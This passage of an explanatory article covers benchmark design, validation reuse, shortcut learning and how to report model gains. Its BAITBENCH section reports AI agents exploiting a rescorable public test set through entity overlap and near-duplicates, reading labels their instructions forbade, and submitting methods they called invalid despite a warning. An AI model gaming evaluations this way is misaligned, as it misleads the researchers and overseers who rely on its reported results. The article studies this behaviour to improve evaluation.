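- **Test-domain validation** uses labelled items from the new domain. To limit this advantage, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one score for each of 20 settings, taken at the end of a training run of fixed length.

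"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" includes Colored MNIST among its seven datasets. In this dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit is a shortcut to its label. In the hardest test, colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% in the test domain. When models were selected using validation data from the training domains, accuracy was about 10% for both ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation, a method meant to ignore patterns that vary between domains. When they were selected using test-domain data, ordinary training reached about 29% and invariant risk minimisation about 58%. Reporting only the second comparison would attribute to the training method an advantage that also depended on labelled test-domain items.

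Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a selection rule, and they asked researchers who select on the test domain to say so. With the same selection rule, none of the methods they tried beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues studied datasets in which a shortcut works for some groups of examples and fails for others. They found that knowing which group each example belongs to matters more for model selection than for training. A benchmark builder who can annotate only some items for shortcuts should therefore start with the validation set.

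Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) reported in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that, on some real datasets, models that do better on data like the training set do worse on data that differs from it. Earlier studies could miss this because they looked at a narrow selection of models. In such cases, choosing a model by its in-domain validation score would lead to the wrong choice.

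### What repeated scoring gives away

A validation set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if the developer never sees its items and none of them appear in training. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions whose answers are coin flips, so no model can do better than 50% on new ones. If a developer submits 200 lists of random guesses and sees the score of each, the luckiest list will get a misleading score of about 54%.

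The developer can do better by combining the lists. About 100 of them will score above 50%, by about 1.3 points on average. Taking a majority vote of those lists on each question gives about 60% on these 1,000 questions, but still 50% on new ones. The gain comes entirely from what the scores revealed about the hidden answers. An agent or researcher who keeps whatever raised the last score also fits the hidden answers this way, though more slowly and usually without meaning to.

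Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a defence in *The reusable holdout*. A program stands between the analyst and the validation data, which they call the holdout:

1. The analyst gets the training set. The program keeps the holdout, and its operator sets a threshold and a budget.
2. The analyst submits a model, and the program scores it on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, to which the program adds a little random noise, the analyst sees only the training score.
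4. If they differ by more, the analyst sees the holdout score with some noise added. The program subtracts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Most answers therefore show only that the training score is about right. An analyst can ask a great many questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. The noise limits how much any single holdout item can affect an answer.

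The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015) introduced in *The Ladder*, protects a competition leaderboard, where many people submit models and want to know who is ahead:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as two percentage points.
2. The program scores each new submission on the hidden answers.
3. If the score beats the team's best posted score by more than one step, the program rounds the new score to the nearest step and posts it.
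4. Otherwise, it shows the previous best score again.

In the coin-flip example, only a few of the 200 lists would change the posted score. The developer could not tell which of the others were above 50%, so could not assemble the vote. However, the developer cannot see real improvements smaller than the step. Blum and Hardt also described a version without a fixed step, which posts a score only if the improvement is large compared with its statistical uncertainty.

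Neither method protects against a shortcut that the training set and the holdout share. A model that learns the "never" rule improves on both sets by about the same amount. The reusable holdout detects no disagreement between the two scores, so it returns the training score and uses none of its budget. The Ladder reports the gain if it is larger than a step. Both results are consistent with the methods' guarantees, which cover only the accuracy of scores on the distribution the holdout came from. To expose the shortcut, a builder still needs a set in which it is absent, balanced or reversed, and that set will also become less reliable if developers can query it freely.

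### BAITBENCH: agents that choose by a public score

In *BAITBENCH* (August 2026), Prasad, Anto and colleagues tested what happens when an AI agent is the developer. They gave each agent a training set, a public test set and a program that scored predictions on the public set, and they kept another test set hidden. The agent could edit its solution and rescore it until time ran out, so the public test set served as a validation set.

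The data were synthetic, with 50 numerical features per row and 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. Each of the three tasks offered a different way to inflate the public score:

- **Entity overlap.** Every row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and each entity has four training rows and one public test row. About 40% of the variation in the target comes from the features, 40% from a fixed offset for each entity and 20% from noise. An honest model can explain at most 40% of the variation. An agent that averages an entity's four training targets can explain about 75% on the public set, but nothing useful on the hidden set, where all the entities are new.
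- **Near-duplicates.** Each public test row has four near-copies in the training set with exactly the same target. Copying that target gives a perfect public score. The hidden rows have no near-copies.
- **No signal.** The labels are coin flips. An agent can beat 50% only by fitting the public labels, either by reading them or by trying many solutions and keeping the luckiest.

Any fresh set of labels would expose the inflated score on the no-signal task. On the other two tasks, a hidden set drawn from the same entities or near-copies would also have given an inflated score, so Prasad and colleagues had to keep the hidden set secret and remove the shortcut from it.

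Seven agents completed 1,258 runs. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged each run from its code, its logs and its scores on both test sets. In 57.1% of these judgements, they concluded that the final solution exploited the public set. In half of the runs, the prompt included a warning against leakage, duplicates, entity overlap and other shortcuts, and an instruction not to keep a solution that relied on them.

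| Agent | Exploiting, no warning | Exploiting, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The warning cut the overall rate by 6.2 points, and GPT-5.4 accounts for more than half of that drop. Kimi K2.5's overall rate makes it look better than it was, because 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments. Among the other 79, the rate was 46.8%.

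The warning often changed what agents wrote more than what they submitted. Prasad and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs, one with the warning and one without, in which the agent exploited the public set both times. With the warning, the share of agents that explicitly called their own method invalid but still submitted it rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not help either. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the exploitation rate was 55.6% without this step and 56.3% with it.

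The exploitation rate was 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for the task with no signal. On the no-signal task, agents often read the public labels to compare candidate models, which their instructions forbade. The judges did not count this as exploitation if the final solution scored near chance on the hidden set and did not incorporate the leak.

In the no-signal task, the only one scored by accuracy, the median gap between public and hidden accuracy was 0.250 for exploiting runs and 0.005 for the rest. This gap measures overfitting to the public labels. The other two tasks contain planted shortcuts and are scored by prediction error. In those tasks, the median error was 1.005 higher on the hidden set than on the public set for exploiting runs and 0.012 higher for the rest.

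The judges saw the hidden scores and had instructions to treat a gap as a sign of exploitation, so the contrast is not independent evidence that they were right. A third judge, from a model family that none of the agents belonged to, flagged a similar share of the runs (59.5%). People agreed with each of the original judges on 19 of 25 cases, most of which were chosen because they were hard to judge.

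The accuracy gap also depends partly on the size of the test set. The smallest version has only 20 public test rows, and a random guesser gets at least 14 of 20 right about 6% of the time. An agent that tries a dozen unrelated solutions therefore has about an even chance of scoring 70% or more at least once.

Newer models have appeared since these runs, and the rates in the table may not apply to them. By November 13, 2026, the leaderboard in *NitiBench+*, a benchmark of Thai law (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), already included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and three Gemini 4 models. BAITBENCH's design is still useful because builders can plant a shortcut of known strength in a validation set and see whether a new agent takes it.

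### What a gap between two sets can mean

A difference between scores on the visible and hidden sets can be a warning sign, but what it means depends on how the builders made the two sets.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues made their validation and test sets as similar as possible. Their benchmark has 1,670 items from court decisions in 17 areas of law. They drew 500 for a hidden test set, with 29 or 30 from each area, and released a validation set of 498 others, chosen the same way. No released item shares a question with a test item. When 13 open-weight models answered both sets, a model's two scores differed by an average of 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and by 0.16 at most.

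Because the validation and test sets are so alike, Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat a validation score far above the test score as a sign that the model has trained on the released items. They cite an earlier example, GSM1k, a private benchmark written to match a public arithmetic one. Its creators found that several model families did up to 13% worse on it than on the public benchmark.

Other models could fall outside the range of 0.16 points. The 13 models answered each item three times, but most of the others on the leaderboard answered only once, which makes the others' scores noisier. The check also finds only leaks that favour the released items. If a model had read the court decisions behind both sets during pretraining, both scores would rise together and no gap would appear. The check would also miss a shortcut common to both sets.

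*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 research tasks, each drawn from a published paper. An AI agent tries to improve on the paper's method, testing its attempts on a visible set of evaluation items. The system then freezes the agent's method and scores it on a hidden set. It uses the gap between the visible and hidden scores to look for methods that work only on the visible set.

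Other AI agents design these two sets. They are instructed to make the sets comparably difficult, but they may put harder inputs, altered inputs or a held-out subgroup in the hidden set. Any such change must be "moderate", so that a sound method still does well and a narrow one scores lower. In one image-classification task, the designer instead alternated the images of each class between the two sets, and acknowledged in its notes that holding out whole classes would be a stronger test for shortcuts. With the alternating split, a score gap between the sets is evidence of overfitting to the visible images, but a shortcut present throughout the images would go undetected.

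Lu and colleagues report that 8% of the runs that started from the paper's method beat it on the visible set but did worse on the hidden set, compared with 5% of the runs that designed a method from scratch. Some of these may be small gains that reversed by chance. Their leaderboard averages the visible and hidden scores, so half of any inflated visible gain still counts.

A model may score lower on the hidden set than on the visible one because it trained on the visible items, because it relied on a shortcut, or because the hidden questions are harder. The gap alone doesn't show which, but two more measurements can. Scoring the same model on new items made exactly like the visible ones tests whether training on the visible items raised its score. Scoring a reference model on both sets tests whether the hidden questions are harder, provided that the reference model has not seen the visible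 items and does not use the shortcut.

| Cause of the gap | Same model, on new items like the visible ones | Reference model, on the hidden set |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage or overfitting to the visible items | Score falls | No fall |
| Shortcut that works only in the visible set | No fall | No fall |
| Harder hidden items | No fall | Score falls |

Suppose a model scores 80% on the visible set, 74% on new items similar to those in it, and 60% on the hidden set. The 6-point drop from the visible set to the new items comes from leakage or overfitting. If the reference model scores 5 points lower on the hidden set than on the visible one, difficulty probably explains about 5 of the remaining 14 points, leaving about 9 for the shortcut. This assumes that the harder items lower both models' scores equally, which is only roughly true.

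Lu and colleagues use the reference measurement to check difficulty. Before fixing a split, the designer has to run the paper's existing method on both sets and redesign the split if the score drops sharply on the hidden one. This check can mislead if the existing method relies on the shortcut, because its score will fall for the same reason as a new method's. Human scores on both sets are often a better reference. Pairs of items that differ only in the shortcut are better still, since they keep difficulty nearly the same.

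### Hidden selection sets and generated test items

When a program searches through many candidates, a builder can limit how much it learns by giving it less information at each stage. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategist*, did this for a system in which one language model writes reasoning procedures for smaller models to follow. They divided each benchmark into four parts:

1. **Training set.** The system sees each candidate's score and its full record of reasoning.
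2. **Validation set.** The system sees only the overall score.
3. **Hidden selection set.** The search never uses these scores to write new candidates. They decide which candidate wins at the end.
4. **Test set.** Only the final check uses these items.

The hidden selection set keeps the many rounds of feedback that shaped the candidates from biasing the choice of a winner. The winner still needs to be scored on a separate test set. With 100 selection items, the most this design allows, the score of a candidate that is right 75% of the time has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so when there are many candidates, part of the best one's lead will be luck. All four parts come from the same benchmark, so a shortcut in that benchmark can help a candidate at every stage.

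A hidden test set can also leak, so Akarajaradwong and colleagues run every model on theirs themselves and have kept 672 items in reserve to replace it. If a program generates the items, the builder can make more. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) publishes 41 engineering problems and the code that generates variants of them. The code uses a private random seed, a number that determines all its random choices, to replace the numerical content of a public problem, such as the properties of a network or the location of a fault. Anyone can inspect how the code generates variants, but can't predict them without the seed. If the seed gets out, the operator has to choose a new one. Publishing an agent's answers to individual cases would also reveal those cases.

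In Trashchenkov's tests, all three agents scored slightly higher on the generated cases than on the public ones, so there was no sign that they had memorised public answers. They could still have used shortcuts, because new cases from an old template have different numbers but the same structure. For example, the generator keeps only cases that a reference program can solve, so an agent loses no points if it never considers whether a problem has a solution. Small families of cases offer less protection even against memorised answers. In one fault-location family, eight draws produced only four different cases.

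New items generated from a template can also repeat its answer patterns, as they did in VSI-Bench. To remove these patterns, the builder has to vary the parts of the template that predict the answer or put whole templates into the hidden set. A generator makes the result easy to check because it can produce thousands of items for a partial-input baseline.

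## What a reported gain measures under each kind of split

When a developer reports a gain of eight points, the model may have improved at the skill being tested, at using a shortcut, or at both. We can use simple arithmetic to calculate how the same models would score under each kind of split, and so see which of these improvements could explain a gain on that split.

### The arithmetic of following a phrase

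Suppose a share *c* of the test items contain a give-away phrase, and the answer that the phrase pointed to in training is right for a share *r* of those items. One model ignores the phrase and is right on a share *q* of the items, whether or not they contain it. A second model has the same skill but always gives the phrase's answer when it sees the phrase. Its accuracy is:

*cr* + (1 − *c*)*q* = *q* + *c*(*r* − *q*)

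Following the phrase therefore changes accuracy by *c*(*r* − *q*). Accuracy rises if the phrase is right more often than the model would be without it, and falls if the phrase is right less often.

In this example, the phrase occurs in 40% of items, there are two labels, and the first model scores 70%. If the phrase predicts the correct label 90% of the time, following it adds 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.7), or 8 points, to the model's score. The table gives the scores of five invented models on five test sets. The filtered set is the matched test set without the items whose labels the phrase predicts correctly.

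| Model | Matched (*r* = 0.9) | Balanced (*r* = 0.5) | Reversed (*r* = 0.1) | Phrase absent | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the phrase | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follows the phrase | 78% | 62% | 46% | 70% | 66% |
| Inverts the phrase | 46% | 62% | 78% | 70% | 72% |
| More skilled, ignores the phrase | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| More skilled, follows the phrase | 81% | 65% | 49% | 75% | 70% |

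The more skilled model in the fourth row loses by three points to the model that only follows the phrase on the matched test, and by the same margin to the model that inverts the phrase on the reversed test. The first three models tie when the phrase is absent. Only the fourth model beats the first on every test set, by five points each time.

The last model has the same extra skill but gains 11 points on the matched test and loses 21 on the reversed one. Its gain almost disappears on the filtered set, where the phrase is always wrong. The test without the phrase measures the five-point gain from skill but does not show that the model relies on the phrase, so a reader needs a second test set to see both.

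Most real models follow a phrase some of the time. If a model follows it on a share *f* of the items that contain it, the change in accuracy is *cf*(*r* − *q*). Its matched and reversed scores then differ by *cf* times the difference in *r*, which is 0.8 here. A 16-point difference in scores would mean the model follows the phrase about half the time.

This assumes the items are equally hard with and without the phrase, and equally hard whether the phrase points to the right or the wrong answer. If the items where it points to the wrong answer are harder, a model will seem to rely on the phrase more than it does.

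The frequency of the phrase can also differ between test sets. In every 100 matched items, the phrase points to the right answer in 36 and the wrong answer in 4. A builder who balances these by dropping items keeps only 4 of each, so the phrase occurs in 12% of the test set instead of 40%. Following it then lowers the score by 2.4 points instead of 8. A small loss on a balanced test set may therefore only mean that the phrase is rare there.

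### How much of a gain could be chance

If a model's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* independent items has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 70% accuracy, this is about 1.4 points with 1,000 items. Removing the 40% of items that contain the phrase leaves 600 and raises the standard error to about 1.9 points. The matched test of 1,000 items has only 40 exceptions, so accuracy on those has a standard error of about 7 points.

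A gain is a difference between two scores, so it has its own standard error. If models with 70% and 75% accuracy make independent errors, the standard error of their difference is 2.0 points on 1,000 test items and 2.6 points on 600. The 95% margin of error on 600 items is about ±5 points, as large as the gain.

In practice, two models often fail on the same items, which makes the comparison more precise. Let *d* be the share of items that exactly one of the models gets right, and let *g* be the gain. The standard error of the gain is then:

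√((*d* − *g*²)/*n*)

If *d* is 20%, the five-point gain has a standard error of 1.4 points with 1,000 items and 1.8 with 600. A reader can't calculate the standard error from the two scores alone, so the developer has to report *d* or an interval for the difference.

Neither formula covers variation between training runs. A method that gains two points in one run may lose two in the next, and a larger test set will not reveal this.

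### The designs compared

| Design | What the builder must know | Items lost | What a gain shows | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched split | Nothing about shortcuts | None | More skill, more use of a shortcut, or both | Learn the phrase |
| Grouped split | The phrase, template, author or source of each item | Items that link the groups | An improvement that carries over to new groups | Use a shortcut that runs through every group |
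| Balanced test set | The phrases to balance, or the part of the item that should not give the answer away | Many if the builder drops items, none if people write counterparts | An improvement that no balanced phrase explains on its own | Combine phrases, or tell new items from old ones |
| Filtered test set | A rule or model that finds items answerable through the shortcut | Sometimes more than half | An improvement on items that this filter could not answer | Avoid the answer the filter would choose |
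| Reversed test set | The phrase's usual answer, or clusters of similar items | None if the builder re-splits everything, most if only existing exceptions go into the test set | Less reliance on the phrase, or reliance on its opposite | Invert the phrase |

A gain on any of these test sets can still come from a shortcut the builder missed. For example, fine-tuning raised scores on the filtered VSI-Bench even without the video.

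Two designs together are harder to game than either alone, but only if the developer reports the two scores separately. In the invented example, the model that follows the phrase and the model that inverts it both average 62% over the matched and reversed tests.

Averages over question types can also mislead. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* notes that a simple classifier can tell with over 99% accuracy whether a VQA question calls for a yes or no, a number, or something else. A developer could therefore send yes/no and number questions to the inverted-guess baseline and the rest to a real model, and get a high average on VQA-CP. The paper suggests reporting several scores instead of one.

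### Two studies with several test sets

Two studies from 2026 show how much the choice of test set can change a result. Matton and colleagues tested six open language models on two tasks. In the first task, the model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the shortcut is a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion. In the second task, the model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is the person's gender.

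In the training data, 95% of the incorrect solutions came with the sentence "I think this solution is incorrect", compared with 5% of the correct ones. In the training biographies, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. Matton and colleagues made matched, balanced and reversed test sets from the same 2,600 solutions and 582 biographies by changing the opinions and genders. The test sets were otherwise identical, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the results.

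The scores below are AUCs averaged over the six models, and 0.5 is again chance level. "Averaging over edits" means rewriting each test item with every possible opinion or gender and averaging the model's answers.

| Task | Method | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.077 |
| Maths | Averaging over edits | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.676 |
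| Maths | Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| Biographies | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Biographies | Averaging over edits | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Biographies | Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.945 |

On the maths task, averaging over edits changes the AUC by −0.29 on the matched test set, +0.09 on the third set and +0.60 on the reversed set. The method would therefore look harmful in a paper that reported only the matched result and very effective in one that reported only the reversed result. Its maths scores are identical on all three sets because the model receives the same inputs after the edits, so they are not evidence of robustness to other changes.

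Accuracy on the reversed tests gives a rough estimate of how often the fine-tuned models followed the shortcut. Every item has an opinion or a gender, so *c* is 1, and a model that always followed the shortcut would score about 5%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored 6.4% on maths and 38.6% on biographies. The models fine-tuned on balanced data scored 71.5% and 86.3%, which can serve as estimates of *q*. By the earlier formula, the ordinary models behaved as if they followed the user's opinion on 98% of the solutions and gender on 59% of the biographies. These estimates are rough because a real model weighs the shortcut against other evidence instead of switching between them.

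The models used the first shortcut even without fine-tuning, scoring 0.948 on the matched maths test, 0.549 on the balanced one and 0.113 on the reversed one. They had evidently already learned to agree with the user. A shortcut can therefore raise scores even on a benchmark with no training set, if the models have already learned it and the test items happen to contain it.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ways to reduce image classifiers' reliance on shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Another was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with an artificial filter that removed some of the image's detail as the shortcut. In both training sets, 95% of images had the usual pairing of shortcut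 and diagnosis.

The table shows AUCs as percentages, averaged over five training runs. The last method combines rebalancing with a penalty that keeps the features used for the diagnosis statistically separate from those used for the shortcut.

| Method | X-rays, original test | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, reversed | Eye scans, original test | Eye scans, balanced | Eye scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
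| Ordinary training | 79 | 79 | 46 | 99 | 92 | 74 |
| Rebalanced training data | 88 | 88 | 84 | 99 | 96 | 90 |
| Rebalancing and penalty | 88 | 88 | 85 | 99 | 99 | 98 |

The model's score of 46 on the reversed X-ray test shows that it used the patient's sex. Seen alone, its score of 79 on both the original and balanced tests might suggest that it did not. The original test is not a matched one, because Müller and Berens strengthened the pairing only in the training data. Rebalancing the training data raised the score on the balanced test by nine points, which is also a clue that the first model used sex, but a reader would need the second model's score to notice it.

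None of the original eye scans had the artificial filter, so testing on them is like using a test set without the phrase. All three methods scored 99 on these scans, although their scores differed by up to 24 points on the reversed test.

Scores on the reversed tests also varied more between runs. With ordinary training, the standard deviation for the X-rays was 1 point on the balanced test and 4 on the reversed one. For the eye scans, it was 5 points on the balanced test and 15 on the reversed one. A gain on a reversed test therefore takes more training runs to confirm than the same gain on a balanced one.

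### When ordinary and shifted accuracy rise together

Many benchmarks use test data from a new source, such as another hospital, without controlling any particular shortcut. Researchers often study these benchmarks by plotting each model's accuracy on ordinary test items against its accuracy on the new, or shifted, ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the two accuracies were strongly correlated across a wide range of models on photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures. The correlation was weaker in some cases, including some artificial image distortions and a set of tissue slides.

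This pattern is now known as accuracy on the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that it reflects the choice of test data, because the shift often leaves the shortcuts working. Otherwise, the pattern would seem to suggest that shortcuts do little harm, since accuracy on the shifted items should fall if models gained ordinary accuracy by exploiting them.

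The earlier formula shows how this can happen. The three models below have the same skill but follow the phrase to different degrees. In one shifted test set the phrase is slightly less reliable than in training, and in the other it is usually wrong.

| Model | Ordinary test (*r* = 0.9) | Mild shift (*r* = 0.8) | Reversal (*r* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the phrase | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follows it half the time | 74% | 72% | 58% |
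| Always follows it | 78% | 74% | 46% |

Under the mild shift, shifted accuracy rises with ordinary accuracy even though the models differ only in how much they use the shortcut. This is because relying on the phrase still gives the correct answer more often than ignoring it. The line slopes down only if *r*, the phrase's accuracy under the shift, falls below *q*, the accuracy of a model that ignores the phrase, which is 0.7 here.

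Salaudeen and colleagues derive general conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed accuracy on the line, so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing robustness to shortcuts. The Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports their advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line and to be wary of averaging results across datasets.

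The slope also depends on which models are plotted, though, so a rising line does not prove that a test set leaves shortcuts intact. Suppose every model follows the phrase whenever it appears, and the models differ only in how accurate they are without it. A model that would score 60% without the phrase gets 72% on the ordinary test and 40% on the reversed one. A model that would score 80% gets 84% on the ordinary test and 52% on the reversed one. The line rises, but both models lose 32 points. Interpreting the slope therefore requires knowing the size of the drop and whether the plotted models rely on shortcuts to different degrees.

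The slope can also change with the quality of the training labels. On Colored MNIST, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found a positive correlation when few labels were wrong and a negative one when many were. On satellite images with noisy labels, the correlation was negative for models that had fitted the noise but stayed positive when training stopped early. A negative correlation can therefore depend on memorised label errors as well as on the shortcut.

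A rising line over a whole test set can also hide a large part where the opposite happens. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such parts in four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure their ordinary accuracy.
2. Record which shifted items each model gets right.
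3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which the models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse.
4. Check the result with models that played no part in the search.

For chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The correlation over the full set can still be strongly positive because accuracy on the remaining 23% of images rises steeply. Roughly, it has to rise more than three times as fast as accuracy on the subset falls.

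Other datasets had smaller subsets of this kind. The largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 contained 25,000 of 52,823 online comments in a toxicity detection test, but only 250 of 3,929 sketches in an object recognition test. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the items that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one, so general difficulty does not explain the result.

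The search selects items because they produce a negative correlation, so the size of a subset does not estimate how often a shortcut fails. Someone still has to examine the items to find out what they have in common. In a wildlife dataset, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the ones left out looked more like the training data, with the animal centered in the frame in daylight. Lighting and position are therefore plausible shortcuts, which a builder could test directly.

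### When the shortcut also works in use

A benchmark builder may object that real data contains shortcuts too. If most of the claims containing "never" that a system will check are false, a model that uses the word as a cue will make fewer mistakes, and the matched score is the right one to report.

The results partly support this objection. In the first table, the model that follows the phrase scores 78% on the matched test, and the more skilled model that ignores it scores 75%. A user whose data has the same pattern would be better off with the first model, which stays ahead as long as the phrase is right more than 82.5% of the time. On the biographies used by Matton and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.992 on the matched test, higher than either method that reduces reliance on gender.

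Whether a link between phrases and labels holds in use depends on where it came from. In FEVER and the Story Cloze Test, the phrases came largely from the crowd workers' assignment. People who make false claims in real life have no such assignment, so there is little reason to expect them to use the same phrases at the same rates. By contrast, the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews comes from real reviewers, so it is more likely to hold in use.

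A pattern can also be real but appear too late to be useful. Stanford HAI describes a collection of X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well on new images from the same collection. But doctors need help with patients who have not yet been treated, and the model could miss a collapsed lung in those patients.

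For some uses, the exceptions matter most. A person who asks a model to check a solution mainly needs to know when their own opinion is wrong. A model that agrees with the user will do well on a test where users are nearly always right, but it will fail when the user is wrong. The exceptions can also matter for fairness. An employer who used the biography classifier would make most of its gender-based errors on male paralegals and female attorneys, however few of them there are.

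The rate may also differ between the places where people use a system. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings (2021)* describes a reference model that scored exceptionally well by relying entirely on an artificial correlation in its test environment, so it would transfer very poorly. In the same experiments, methods meant to generalise better than ordinary training gained significantly only when the correlation was extreme. A developer may therefore gain little from using a special method to suppress a weak shortcut.

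The builder can settle much of this by measuring how often the phrase is right on real items. If it is right in 90 of 100 labelled real items that contain it, its true rate is probably within six points of 90%. That justifies relying on the phrase rather than the 75% model in this example, as long as the sample represents the intended use and the rate does not change later.

When no sample of real data is available, practitioners have to choose a benchmark by its similarity to their own problem. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that benchmarks for shortcut-reducing methods disagree substantially, and that the best methods on one can do poorly on another. They advise using the most similar benchmark to choose a method. A matched score and a reversed score can both be correct, but a user needs the one from the split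 whose pattern is closer to the data they will have.

### What to report with a gain

A reader can interpret a gain only if the developer describes the comparison as well as the scores. The following details matter most:

- How the builder assigned items to each set, including any grouping key, balanced phrases or filter model.
- How often the main known phrases occur in the training, validation and test sets, and how often each one points to the right answer. These are the *c* and *r* of the formula.
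- What validation data the developer used, how many candidates they compared and how often they saw a test score. In BAITBENCH, agents that could rescore their work freely often exploited the public test set.
- Whether the old and new methods had the same base model, training data and tuning effort. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), earlier gains on image benchmarks came largely from inconsistent evaluation.
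- The scores of the same trained models on an ordinary test set and on at least one where the shortcut is absent, balanced or reversed, with separate accuracies for items where the phrase is right and where it is wrong.
- The score of a partial-input baseline on each test set, and how much of the gain remains when both models see only part of the input.
- The number of items and groups, an interval for the difference between the models, and the variation between training runs.

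Comparing scores with and without part of the input can change how a gain should be interpreted, even when the shortcut isn't a particular phrase. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images. On MMMU, using a larger language model raised the score more than providing the images did, and scores without the images rose too. On VSI-Bench, scores without the video stayed flat as the language model grew, and the gains came from vision.

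To give these details, the developer of the last model in the first table would report that it gained 11 points on the matched test and 5 where the phrase was absent, but lost 21 on the reversed test. A reader could tell that the model had become more skilled but also relied heavily on the phrase, and could then decide whether the phrase will be reliable in their own data.
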